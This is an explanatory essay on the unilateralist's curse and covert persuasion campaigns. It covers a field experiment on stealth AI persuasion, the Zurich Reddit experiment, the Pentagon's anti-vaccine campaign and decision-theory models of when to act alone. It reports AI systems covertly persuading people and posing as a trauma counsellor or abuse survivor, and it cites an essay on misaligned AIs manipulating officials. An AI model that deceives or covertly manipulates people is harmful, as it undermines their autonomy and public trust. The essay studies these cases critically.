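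The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. If the participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so stealth persuasion may have had no effect on the vote.

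One reason is that 40% of the stealth group never encountered the topic, basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so to create more openings, the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. They had chosen basic income partly because it relates to many everyday subjects. Other issues came up much less often. Only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

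But lack of contact explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who encountered the arguments because of the experiment was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the overt effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but the researchers found no sign that the extra messages persuaded them more. The messages may have said too little about basic income. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one.

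Some users also noticed the persuasion. The stealth group was slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences, of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, were larger than the change in political attitudes. However, the group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and used it about as often.

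The experiment covered one issue, on which many people had no settled view, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised one. It tested an assistant, not a social media campaign, in which many accounts might give the impression that opinion was already changing. The two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had a deliberately restrained instruction and no special training in persuasion, so a determined company might achieve more. On the other hand, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant often, which gave it more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

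Neither experiment tested the persuasion of political leaders, so it would be a mistake to apply either the 1-point or the 21-point result to them. A campaign would not need millions of conversations to reach a minister, but ministers have advisers, opponents and limited time.

### Two readings of the gap

Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than holding the conversation. People have to notice a message and care about it before its quality can matter, and this limits good campaigns as much as bad ones. The field experiment, published about three months later, supports this view. Velez and colleagues likewise conclude that experiments that require people to have the conversation probably overstate the danger to democracies.

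The field result may instead reflect the limits of one restrained assistant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay about much more capable systems, describes a hypothetical AI that targets a person along with their close allies, their constituents and almost everything they see on social media. Such an AI would not have to wait for somebody to mention the right topic. The essay concerns AI systems pursuing their own aims, but an organisation that controlled such a system could use the same ability.

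For present systems, the first reading has better support, because it rests on a measurement and the second on a forecast. But the field experiment does not settle the matter for every covert campaign, because "stealth" in the experiment meant hiding the intention to persuade. A covert campaign can argue openly and hide only who is paying for it. If such a campaign got people into long conversations, its effect might be closer to that of the overt conversation, although it would still have to attract their attention. None of these studies measured the effect of long, openly persuasive conversations in which the funder was hidden.

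A campaign may gain very little by concealing its use of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research so far has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. If that holds up, the tenth organisation could disclose its use of AI and lose little persuasive effect.

The disagreement matters for the curse even if one side is eventually proved right. Two careful organisations could read these studies, and one could expect a campaign to move a vote by 1 point while the other expects 21. They would also have to estimate whether the change would last, whether politicians would respond, and whether a halt would restrain the right people. Errors at each step could easily be large compared with the true value of the campaign, and the curse is worst when they are.

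Earlier research may also have biased everyone's estimates in the same direction. As Velez and colleagues point out, nearly all of it came from experiments that guaranteed a conversation would take place. Organisations that expected the same results in ordinary life would all have overestimated what a campaign could achieve, and comparing their estimates would not have revealed the mistake. The field experiment can correct this error, but only among people who learn of the experiment and accept that it applies to the campaign they are considering.

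### Is one campaign enough?

The basic model assumes that a single campaign produces the whole effect, good or bad. This looks doubtful for the benefit. A shift of 1 point would rarely bring about a halt, and if it faded as quickly as the effects of the AI conversations did, only about a seventh of a point would remain after some months. A halt would probably require the combined effect of several campaigns, or one campaign that continued for years, unless the decision was very close. Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election, and one campaign might similarly decide a narrow parliamentary vote on a halt.

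A single campaign could do harm much more easily than good, because its exposure might discredit honest warnings about AI. Schroeder and colleagues expect trust in platforms and other users to decline further as people realise how much online speech may come from machines. They also warn that real people may be falsely accused of being bots. Sincere supporters of a halt would be easy targets for that accusation after a covert campaign for one was exposed.

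The damage from one exposure is uncertain, because none of these studies measured what happens to a good cause when people discover that some of its supporters were fake. In the field experiment, suspicion did not noticeably lower trust in the assistant, but nobody had publicly accused its makers of anything. Discovery seems realistic. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect a chatbot's hidden instruction by auditing its answers, since the persuasion has to appear there.

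If benefits accumulate slowly and one exposure can spoil everything, a new problem appears. The following numbers are invented to illustrate it. Suppose that each campaign produces 1 unit of benefit if all of them stay secret, and that each has an independent 20% chance of exposure. A single exposure destroys everyone's gains and costs another 2 units in lost trust, however many campaigns come to light. The expected total value of n campaigns is then

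T(n) = n × 0.8^n − 2 × (1 − 0.8^n)

where 0.8^n is the probability that all n stay secret. One campaign is worth +0.4 units, and three together are worth about +0.56. Six are worth only +0.1, and ten are worth −0.7.

In this example, each of the ten organisations could be right that its own campaign would be worthwhile if it were the only one, yet together the campaigns would do harm. This is closer to overfishing, with public trust as the shared stock, than to the unilateralist's curse, because none of the organisations has overestimated anything. Secrecy makes the problem harder to avoid, because an organisation can't count campaigns it doesn't know about. The curse then adds to the problem, because organisations that overrate their campaigns increase the number being run.

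### Does it matter who runs it?

In the model, a campaign has the same value whoever runs it, but the ratings from 1 to 5 suggest that operators differ greatly in what they can achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues also distinguish people who use persuasive AI from the companies that supply it. Even if both sides of a contest have access to the best models, the suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

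The harm from exposure would also vary by actor. If an AI company had secretly campaigned for a halt, the public might suspect it of trying to stop its competitors. A small charity would attract less attention but might lose the trust it depends on. It therefore makes sense to divide the value of a campaign into a part common to all actors, such as whether a halt won by deception would last, and a part that depends on who acts. The curse applies directly to the common part. The second part can make the outcome better or worse, depending on whether the most optimistic actor is also the most competent, which the model does not guarantee.

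People who run campaigns may be especially poor judges of their own competence. OpenAI warned that the Russian operators' reports could not be taken at face value, because the operators claimed credit for events in which they had played no part. The operators had superiors to impress, and a charity might have donors to impress. If such reports shape the next decision, estimates of a campaign's value will be too high on average, and the curse will be worse than in the basic model.

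### Would rival campaigns cancel out?

The tenth organisation might expect opponents of a halt to run hidden campaigns too, and see its own as restoring the balance. But the campaigns would not necessarily cancel out, even with equal effort on both sides. In the field experiment, stealth persuasion moved opponents of basic income towards it by 0.057 standard deviations but moved supporters away from it by only 0.022. The overt conversation moved supporters more (0.42) than opponents (0.22). The researchers made the stealth comparison after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence that stealth persuasion works better in one direction.

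Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-intentioned groups of AI agents could counter malicious ones, because online platforms often reward outrage and fear, and because people with good intentions are less willing to use deception and impersonation. An organisation planning a covert campaign has already given up some of that restraint, and would have to give up more to compete on more equal terms.

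If two opposing campaigns did cancel out exactly, public opinion would end where it began, but there would be two secrets to expose and more fake speech for people to distrust. An organisation that assesses its own campaign without considering the likely response will therefore tend to overrate it. This is an inference from how opposing campaigns would interact, since the experiments tested one persuader at a time.

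### Can changed opinion be the judge?

If most people came to support the halt and were glad of it, their approval would be weak evidence that the campaign was justified, because the campaign would have helped produce it. In the study of AI and expert persuaders, the proportion of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. People who had been misled could therefore sincerely report that the conversation had informed them.

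The other nine organisations face the same difficulty. They might take a change in public opinion as evidence that people had independently recognised the danger, when the tenth organisation had partly caused it. Schroeder and colleagues note that a crowd's reliability depends on independent judgements, and that coordinated AI accounts can make a few sources look like many. They also describe propaganda networks that seem to target the training data of future AI models. An organisation that asked its AI whether the public really wanted a halt could then get an answer shaped by another organisation's campaign.

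The model avoids this problem by assuming that the actors' opinions do not change a campaign's true value. To apply it, an organisation would need a way to test that value which its campaign could not influence merely by being persuasive. A comparison group, like the one in the field experiment, could show how far the campaign had moved opinion, but not whether the change was in the right direction. The organisation could also write down beforehand what it expected a halt to achieve, such as fewer dangerous systems in operation, and check that later. The main purpose, preventing a catastrophe, would be the hardest to check, because if none followed, the organisation would still not know whether its campaign was the reason.

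## Who decided in the covert campaigns that came to light?

The ten organisations are imaginary, and OpenAI's reports on real operations cover what the operators posted in far more detail than who decided to start. The decisions behind two other campaigns are better documented. In 2024 and 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with unsuspecting people on Reddit. In 2020 and 2021, the US military used fake accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines. The military campaign did not depend on AI, but officials argued over whether to run it, and some later told reporters what they had said.

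### The Zurich experiment

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. People post an opinion they hold, invite others to argue against it, and give an award called a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI-generated comments.

In April 2024, the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received a request to review the ethics of a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One of the project's four studies would put chatbots into online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The faculty's ethics committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their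 approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that such advice is not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

The researchers could not have run the experiment as planned without breaking the forum's rules, which banned what the experiment required. They went ahead in November 2024. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft of their results, states that the committee approved the study but omits the committee's advice about the rules.

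It is also unclear how much of the eventual experiment the committee had seen. In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators (the CMV Mod Team) said the researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which lets a committee review several studies before the details of each are final. The moderators also said the researchers switched during the experiment from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones, without consulting it again.

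A researcher checked every comment before it was posted, and the team considered this enough to prevent harm. For some comments, an AI first inferred the recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. That AI's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, though the moderators put the total at about 1,700. Jaidka and Ahmed classified the comments with an AI model and checked samples by hand. They found that the AI that wrote the comments claimed an identity in 43% of them, such as a profession or a personal experience. One account posed as a survivor of statutory rape and another as a trauma counsellor.

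Nobody asked the forum's users, its moderators or Reddit for permission. The moderators wrote that if the researchers had contacted them beforehand, "we would have declined". The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes their explanation that "an unaware setting was necessary", since people behave differently when they expect someone to try to persuade them.

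That is a reason for not telling the users, but a much weaker reason for not telling the moderators. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may sometimes do without participants' consent if no other method can answer an important question, the risk is low, and they explain themselves afterwards and let people withdraw their data. But she says research in a community also needs the consent of whoever has authority there, just as research in a school needs the agreement of its administration, so she would have required the moderators' authorisation.

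The researchers could have approached the moderators in confidence. A moderator might have told the users and ruined the experiment, but the more obvious obstacle was that the moderators would refuse. They do not refuse all researchers, though. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one moderator said the team was happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies.

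Other researchers have studied AI persuasion without deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* later tested hidden persuasion on people who knew they were in a study. Neither method reproduces a live forum full of unsuspecting users, so the Zurich researchers could still say they had learned something extra. They reported that the AI changed people's views three to six times as often as human commenters did. They trusted their own judgement on whether the extra knowledge was worth the deception.

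### What stopped the experiment?

Nobody stopped the experiment, which the researchers say was already over when they contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, although Jaidka and Ahmed's summary describes it as halted after an ethical backlash. The moderators told the forum's users about it on 26 April, after giving the university time to respond to a complaint.

Efforts to catch fake accounts came closest to stopping the experiment. Within two weeks of launch, "shadow bans" had hidden the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts from other users, but the other 13 carried on. Reddit later told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Such detection might have ended the experiment by luck, without anyone weighing whether it was worth doing.

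After the disclosure, the committee told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that it could not legally prevent publication. In the university's opinion, the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, so the experiment lost much of the benefit meant to justify it.

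According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so no Zurich researchers or students were working on it while it ran. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she did not know whether the university or individuals had conducted it. If the university's account is right, the only body that reviewed the plan had advised someone who no longer worked at the university when the experiment began.

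### The Pentagon's vaccine campaign

The US military decided on its campaign against Chinese vaccines after hearing strong objections. Reuters interviewed more than two dozen officials, contractors and researchers for its investigation, which TimesLIVE carries in full as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*.

The military had needed approval from American embassy officials to run a psychological operation in a country during peacetime. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. The order let commanders bypass the State Department when running such operations against those two rivals. Congress also passed a spending bill that year authorising clandestine influence operations outside war zones.

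In early 2020, China was offering masks and vaccines to poorer countries while its officials suggested that the US Army had brought the coronavirus to China. General Jonathan Braga, who was in charge of US special operations in the Pacific, pressed his superiors to respond. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing in video calls that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. One former diplomat recalled warning that the relationship with the Philippines was "hanging from a thread".

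Embassy officials could have blocked the operation under the old rule, but Esper's order let the Pentagon proceed despite objections, and it did. Soldiers and contractors in Florida ran accounts that posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks and test kits. The accounts also attacked Sinovac, the Chinese vaccine that would be the main one available in the Philippines for about a year. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X.

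The simple model of the curse gives a rough idea of how much one required consent can matter. Suppose that a commander and an embassy each estimate the value of a campaign, with independent errors of the usual size. These probabilities are an original illustration and do not come from Reuters:

| Who has to approve | A harmful campaign (V* = −1) goes ahead | A good campaign (V* = +1) goes ahead |
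|---|---|---|
| A commander and an embassy | 2.5% | 71% |
| A commander alone | 16% | 84% |
| Either of two commanders | 29% | 97% |

Removing the requirement for embassy consent makes the harmful campaign about six times as likely. If the commander and the embassy rely on much the same information, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the embassy's veto helps less, and the harmful campaign goes ahead 6% of the time despite it. The veto also blocks more good campaigns. Three former Pentagon officials told Reuters that the need for embassy approval had often hampered commanders who wanted to answer Chinese messages quickly.

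The last row of the table matters because Esper's order freed more than one commander. US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, launched its own version of the campaign. It tried to frighten Muslims by claiming that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied. The decisions were less independent than in the table, since both commands belonged to the same military and Braga had to persuade his superiors. But the order let the Pentagon make a decision alone that had previously required two institutions to agree, and the campaign then spread to several regions.

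The embassy's consent was probably worth more than these figures indicate. The model treats a commander's mistake as a random error in estimating the campaign's total value, but a senior officer involved in the campaign told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective". The military seems to have left the main harm out of its estimate. Diplomats who dealt with the affected countries were better placed to notice the omission, and several did.

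### How the vaccine campaign ended

Facebook's executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The military replied that it used many of them for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It also promised to stop spreading propaganda about Covid-19. Some of the accounts stayed active on Facebook, and the campaign continued.

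Shortly after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Facebook took the matter to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. Facebook could instead have acted as a spoiler by removing every account or exposing the campaign. That spring, the council ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging. Reuters found that some anti-vaccine posts continued through April and that other deceptive messages about Covid-19 continued into the summer.

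A later American document gives an even later end date. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that the US government sent the document to the Philippines in June 2024 and admitted in it to spreading propaganda against Sinovac. Pearls and Irritations' *US military admits ‘missteps’ for anti-vax propaganda* quotes a passage in which the Pentagon says its messages about Covid-19's origins and vaccines ceased in August 2021. If so, the campaign continued for months after the White House's order.

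White House officials stopped the campaign because they feared it would make people in developing countries less willing to accept vaccines. The diplomats had opposed it for a similar reason but lacked the power to stop it. But a new administration with a strong commitment to vaccination had also taken office, so the outcome may have depended on an election as much as on the chain of command.

The Pentagon had rescinded parts of Esper's order by the time Reuters published its investigation in June 2024. The new rules required commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the countries they wanted to influence, and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. This restored some of the control the order had removed, though Reuters does not say that an embassy could again veto an operation.

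Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine had already led many Filipinos to distrust vaccines.

Health experts told Reuters that distrust of one vaccine can spread to others, and they compared the campaign to the CIA's use of a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The discovery of that programme led to a backlash against an unrelated polio vaccination campaign, including attacks on health workers, which contributed to the disease's return. Persuasion experiments have not measured how the discovery of a covert campaign affects an honest cause, so this case is useful evidence for the concern that a secret campaign could discredit honest warnings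 about AI. But it is only one case, and the CIA's misuse of a medical service that people relied on may provoke more anger than a dishonest argument would.

### Hidden persuasion about AI policy

Undisclosed campaigns also appear to be influencing the debate about AI itself. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. It found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that appear to have gone through one marketing company, Urban Legend. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor.

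The evidence is circumstantial. Model Republic found the posts by looking for links that passed through the same tracking address, which it connects to Urban Legend. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, so it has a side in the dispute. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. For most of the campaigns, Model Republic has not established who paid or who decided to run them.

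These were mainly campaigns by human influencers, although some of the articles they promoted appeared on a site whose other editorials were rated as largely AI-generated. Most of the articles argued against regulation, attacked AI companies as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on selling chips to China. Only three took a cautious or pro-safety position. If a sponsor who feared an AI catastrophe paid for those three, that would be a small real example of what the tenth organisation is considering, but the report does not identify such a sponsor.

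If Urban Legend works as it appears to, a single sponsor could easily launch a campaign. The company seems to work for clients with conflicting aims, and it draws on a large pool of influencers. A sponsor would need only enough influencers willing to take the money, so one influencer's refusal would not prevent the campaign.

### The curse or weak oversight?

The unilateralist's curse can explain a campaign only if several well-meaning actors could have run it and it happened because one of them rated it more highly than the others did. Weak oversight is a simpler explanation, in which one actor wanted to do something harmful and nobody who could have stopped it did.

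The Zurich experiment fits the curse better than the vaccine campaign does. The researchers wanted to show how malicious people could use AI, and they said they had acted in good faith. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who felt violated by the experiment, still told Ho that he thought they were "well-meaning". They may also have hoped to advance their careers, since they described their study as the first large field experiment on AI persuasion. Still, the officer who told Reuters that the vaccine campaign's aim was to "drag China through the mud" resembles the conscientious actors in the model much less than they do.

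Many other research groups could probably have run the same experiment. The researchers' draft cites a series of earlier studies of AI persuasion, which it says took place in controlled, artificial settings. Those teams may have considered a secret experiment on a live forum and rejected it as harmful, as the curse requires. They may equally never have thought of it, or have worked under stricter committees. Nobody has counted the groups that could have acted and chose not to.

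Without that count, very different explanations can fit the same event. Suppose that 50 research groups could have run the experiment and that each had an independent 3% chance of deciding to. There would be a 78% chance that at least one would do so. Now suppose that only one group could have run it, and that lax oversight gave it a 78% chance of going ahead. An outsider who learns of one secret experiment can't tell from that alone which case produced it. The two cases also call for different remedies. Discouraging the group responsible would solve the problem in the second case, but in the first, 49 other groups could still run the experiment.

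The vaccine campaign is weaker evidence for the curse. The six diplomats who objected could not have launched it themselves, so they had no opportunity to decline. Their goals also differed from the military's. The military wanted to damage China's reputation, while the diplomats wanted to protect a relationship and avoid spreading fear in a pandemic. Much of their disagreement therefore came from these different goals rather than from one side overestimating the campaign's true value. Weak oversight explains the campaign well enough, and the remedy was to restore some of the control that the Pentagon had removed.

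Even so, both explanations can be true of the same event. Oversight determines whether an actor can go ahead alone, and the curse describes what tends to happen when many actors can. The Zurich committee's advice was not binding, so any group that received such advice could ignore it. Esper's order gave military commanders similar freedom.

Both groups of decision-makers also went ahead knowing that others objected. The diplomats had told the Pentagon directly. The Zurich researchers had not asked the moderators, but the forum's rules already prohibited what they did, and the researchers acknowledged breaking them. So even if the tenth organisation learned that the other nine objected, it might still go ahead.

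These examples are not good evidence that covert campaigns usually fail or do harm, because they include only campaigns that came to light. The Zurich researchers disclosed their own experiment, as they had planned to. The military campaign was unusually easy to trace, and a Pentagon audit blamed its main contractor for hiding the accounts poorly. Better-hidden campaigns may never be discovered, and a secret campaign that did some good would give people less reason to complain or investigate.

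It is unclear whether the Zurich experiment did more harm than good. The university thought the risks were minimal, while Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, feared that users would no longer trust that they were talking to people. Nobody has measured the damage to the forum, and the researchers withdrew the results that might have been weighed against it. If informed people still disagree after the experiment, the researchers could hardly have settled the question beforehand from their own estimate alone.

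## Can an actor allow for the curse without asking anyone?

The tenth organisation may have no safe way to ask the other nine what they think, but it can consider what their refusal would mean. In the basic model, one campaign produces the whole effect, so the organisation's choice is decisive only if all the others decline. It can therefore allow for the curse by supposing that they have declined and judging the campaign on that basis.

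Bidders use much the same reasoning in bid shading, which means lowering an offer to avoid the winner's curse. A bidder doesn't know whether it will win, but it can choose its bid as if it will, because it pays nothing if it loses. The tenth organisation can likewise decide as if the others have declined, without knowing whether they have, because its decision makes no difference if one of them is going to run the campaign anyway.

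### How high should the bar be?

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how optimistic an actor should be before acting. They assume that the true values of possible campaigns follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the actors' errors are independent and follow the same curve. Every actor goes ahead only if its estimate is above a threshold T, which is the same for all of them. The best T is the one that gives the largest value of

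E[ V* × (1 − Φ(T − V*)^N) ]

where E is the average over all possible campaigns and Φ(T − V*) is the probability that one actor's estimate falls short of T. The expression in brackets is therefore the probability that at least one of the N actors goes ahead.

The best threshold is zero for a single actor, 0.54 for two, and 1 for four, which is as large as the typical error.

With two actors, the threshold for acting is 0.54 because each must allow for the possibility that the other's estimate is lower. Under these assumptions, half of any apparent benefit is error on average, so an actor with an estimate of 0.54 would ordinarily expect a true value of 0.27. If it also supposes that the other actor's estimate fell below 0.54, it should expect a true value of zero, which gives it no reason to prefer acting to refraining.

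Bostrom and colleagues do not give a figure for ten actors, but their formula gives a threshold of about 1.5. If all ten organisations used it, a harmful campaign at V* = −1 would go ahead about 6% of the time, down from 82%, while a good campaign at V* = +1 would still go ahead about 97% of the time. The average benefit per campaign considered would rise from 0.14 units to 0.34, compared with the 0.28 that one organisation would achieve alone and the 0.38 that all ten would achieve by pooling their estimates.

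The same reasoning helps when any one actor can block a joint undertaking. An organisation inclined to refuse to sign a joint public warning should suppose that the other nine have agreed to sign, since otherwise its refusal changes nothing. If each of the ten refused only when its estimate was below −1.5, a warning with a true value of +1 would fail about 6% of the time instead of 82%.

These results hold only if every actor knows how campaigns' true values are distributed, how large everyone's errors are, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually apply the method, because people's ability to calculate is limited and real costs and benefits rarely come as single, comparable numbers.

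### Why acting on one's own impression defeats itself

A simpler version of the problem replaces the numerical estimates with yes-or-no impressions. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adapts an argument about juries that the political theorists Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. It accepts the mathematics of the curse but objects that informal discussions leave out the condition that each actor simply does whatever its own judgement recommends. The essay argues that rational actors would not do that.

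In this version a campaign is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each of N actors privately forms a favourable or unfavourable impression of it. Each impression is correct with probability r, independently of the others. All the actors want the same outcome, and they decide at the same time without communicating.

They also share an action threshold, q, which is how probable it must be that the campaign is good before an actor thinks it worth running. The threshold depends on what is at stake either way. If a bad campaign would do harm H and a good one would bring benefit B, then

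q = H / (H + B)

When the harm and the benefit would be equal, q is 0.5. If the harm would be three times the benefit, q is 0.75, and an actor should want to be at least 75% sure. Someone who thinks a campaign might avert human extinction could arrive at a very low q, but whether that would justify acting alone is a separate question.

Now take fifteen actors who are each right 75% of the time, with q = 0.5, and suppose that everyone plans to act on a favourable impression. One of them has such an impression and asks what follows if it is decisive. The other fourteen must all have held back, so all fourteen must have had unfavourable impressions. The probability that the campaign is good, given one favourable impression and N − 1 unfavourable ones, is

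1 / (1 + (r / (1 − r))^(N − 2))

This probability is about one in 1.6 million for fifteen actors, and only 25% even for three. The actor should therefore hold back, even though its own impression was favourable and it has heard nothing from anyone else. This means that it is not a Nash equilibrium for every actor to act on its own impression. In a Nash equilibrium, no actor could do better by changing only its own strategy.

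Universal inaction is not an equilibrium either. If every actor has resolved to do nothing, their inaction no longer reveals anything about their impressions. An actor who finds itself decisive then has only its own favourable impression to go on. That impression is right 75% of the time, well above the action threshold, so the actor should go ahead.

### Acting some of the time

The remaining option is a mixed strategy, which leaves part of the decision to chance. An actor with an unfavourable impression never acts, and an actor with a favourable one acts with some probability a. At the right value of a, the other actors' inaction is just informative enough that a decisive actor is indifferent between acting and holding back.

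If the campaign is good, any given actor has a favourable impression with probability r, so it holds back with probability 1 − ra. If the campaign is bad, it holds back with probability 1 − (1 − r)a, which is higher. By Bayes' rule, a decisive actor with a favourable impression is indifferent when

r(1 − ra)^(N − 1) / [ r(1 − ra)^(N − 1) + (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)a)^(N − 1) ] = q

The left-hand side is the probability that the campaign is good, given the actor's own impression and everyone else's inaction. Solving for a gives

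a = (K − 1) / (rK + r − 1), where K = [ r(1 − q) / ((1 − r)q) ]^(1/(N − 1))

If this comes out above 1, actors should always act on a favourable impression, and if it comes out below 0, they never should.

For the fifteen actors, a is about 15%. Each would then hold back 96.4% of the time if the campaign were bad and 89.1% of the time if it were good, so one actor's inaction is very weak evidence that it is bad. Inaction by all fourteen others favours "bad" by three to one, which exactly cancels the three-to-one support for "good" from the decisive actor's own impression.

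The next table compares this with other ways for the fifteen to decide. The average error is for the case where good and bad campaigns are equally common.

| How fifteen actors decide | A bad campaign goes ahead | A good campaign goes ahead | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own impression | 99% | nearly 100% | 49% |
| Each acts on 15% of favourable impressions | 43% | 82% | 30% |
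| One named actor decides | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 98% | 2% |

Private caution more than halves the risk of a bad campaign but also prevents some good ones. It leaves the group far worse off than a vote would, and slightly worse off than letting one actor decide and ignoring the other fourteen. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, anticipated this, noting that a group might do better if it could assign its members different roles. To do so, the members would first have to agree on who the one actor was.

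With numerical estimates, ten cautious actors did better than one alone, but here fifteen do worse because they can't tell a strong impression from a weak one. When estimates vary in strength, a high threshold lets through only the strongest, which usually come from good campaigns. When every favourable impression looks the same, actors have to choose at random which ones to act on, and a random choice is as likely to keep a mistaken impression as a correct one. Real organisations can tell a strong case from a marginal one, so they would have little reason to choose at random.

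Adding actors does not bring back the original form of the curse. A bad campaign goes ahead 44% of the time with two actors and 42% with a hundred, when each acts on only 2% of its favourable impressions. But private caution, unlike a vote, doesn't become more reliable in a larger group. The chance that a good campaign goes ahead falls from 94% with two actors to 81% with a hundred. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* therefore concludes that even Bostrom and colleagues were too optimistic in suggesting that sufficiently rational actors would escape the curse.

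The action threshold matters much more than the number of actors:

| Action threshold (q) | Chance of acting on a favourable impression | A bad campaign goes ahead | A good campaign goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 43% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 12% | 33% |
| 0.75 or higher | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, one favourable impression isn't enough to justify a campaign even before the actor considers what the others think. But allowing for the curse doesn't restrain people who think they have very little to lose by acting. Suppose three actors are each 60% accurate and q is 0.1. Even if all three had unfavourable impressions, the campaign would have a 23% chance of being good, so a perfectly rational actor would run it despite believing it was probably harmful.

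### A weak reason to cooperate

Armstrong proved that the best strategy for identical actors who can't communicate is always a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could improve the expected outcome by being the only one to depart from it. But he also proved that if the strategy involves chance, one actor can depart from it without making the expected outcome worse. Suppose one of the fifteen acts on every favourable impression while the rest still act on only 15% of theirs. A bad campaign now goes ahead 55% of the time instead of 43%, and a good one 95% of the time instead of 82%. The two changes cancel out, so the average error stays at 30%.

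So no actor has a reason of its own to be as cautious as the strategy requires, even though the result depends on most of them being that cautious. If five of the fifteen decided that their own restraint made no difference and gave it up, a bad campaign would go ahead 84% of the time and the average error would rise to 42%.

With numerical estimates, a single incautious actor does raise the risk. If nine of the ten organisations use the threshold of 1.5 and the other acts on any estimate above zero, the risk at V* = −1 rises from 6% to about 20%. If instead only one of the ten allows for the curse, the other nine act on any positive estimate, so one of them would already have started almost any campaign worth running. If none of them has acted, all nine must think that the campaign would do harm. The careful organisation would need an estimate of about 7 to outweigh that, which it would practically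 never have.

### Do people reason this way?

No published experiment seems to have put people or AI agents in a unilateralist situation and measured how often the most optimistic one acts. The closest evidence comes from juries and auctions, where people also have to consider what it would imply if their choice decided the outcome.

When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can block a conviction. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which would be strong evidence of guilt. A juror who reasons this way may vote to convict despite private evidence of innocence. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three or six people, who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction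 when their own information pointed to innocence.

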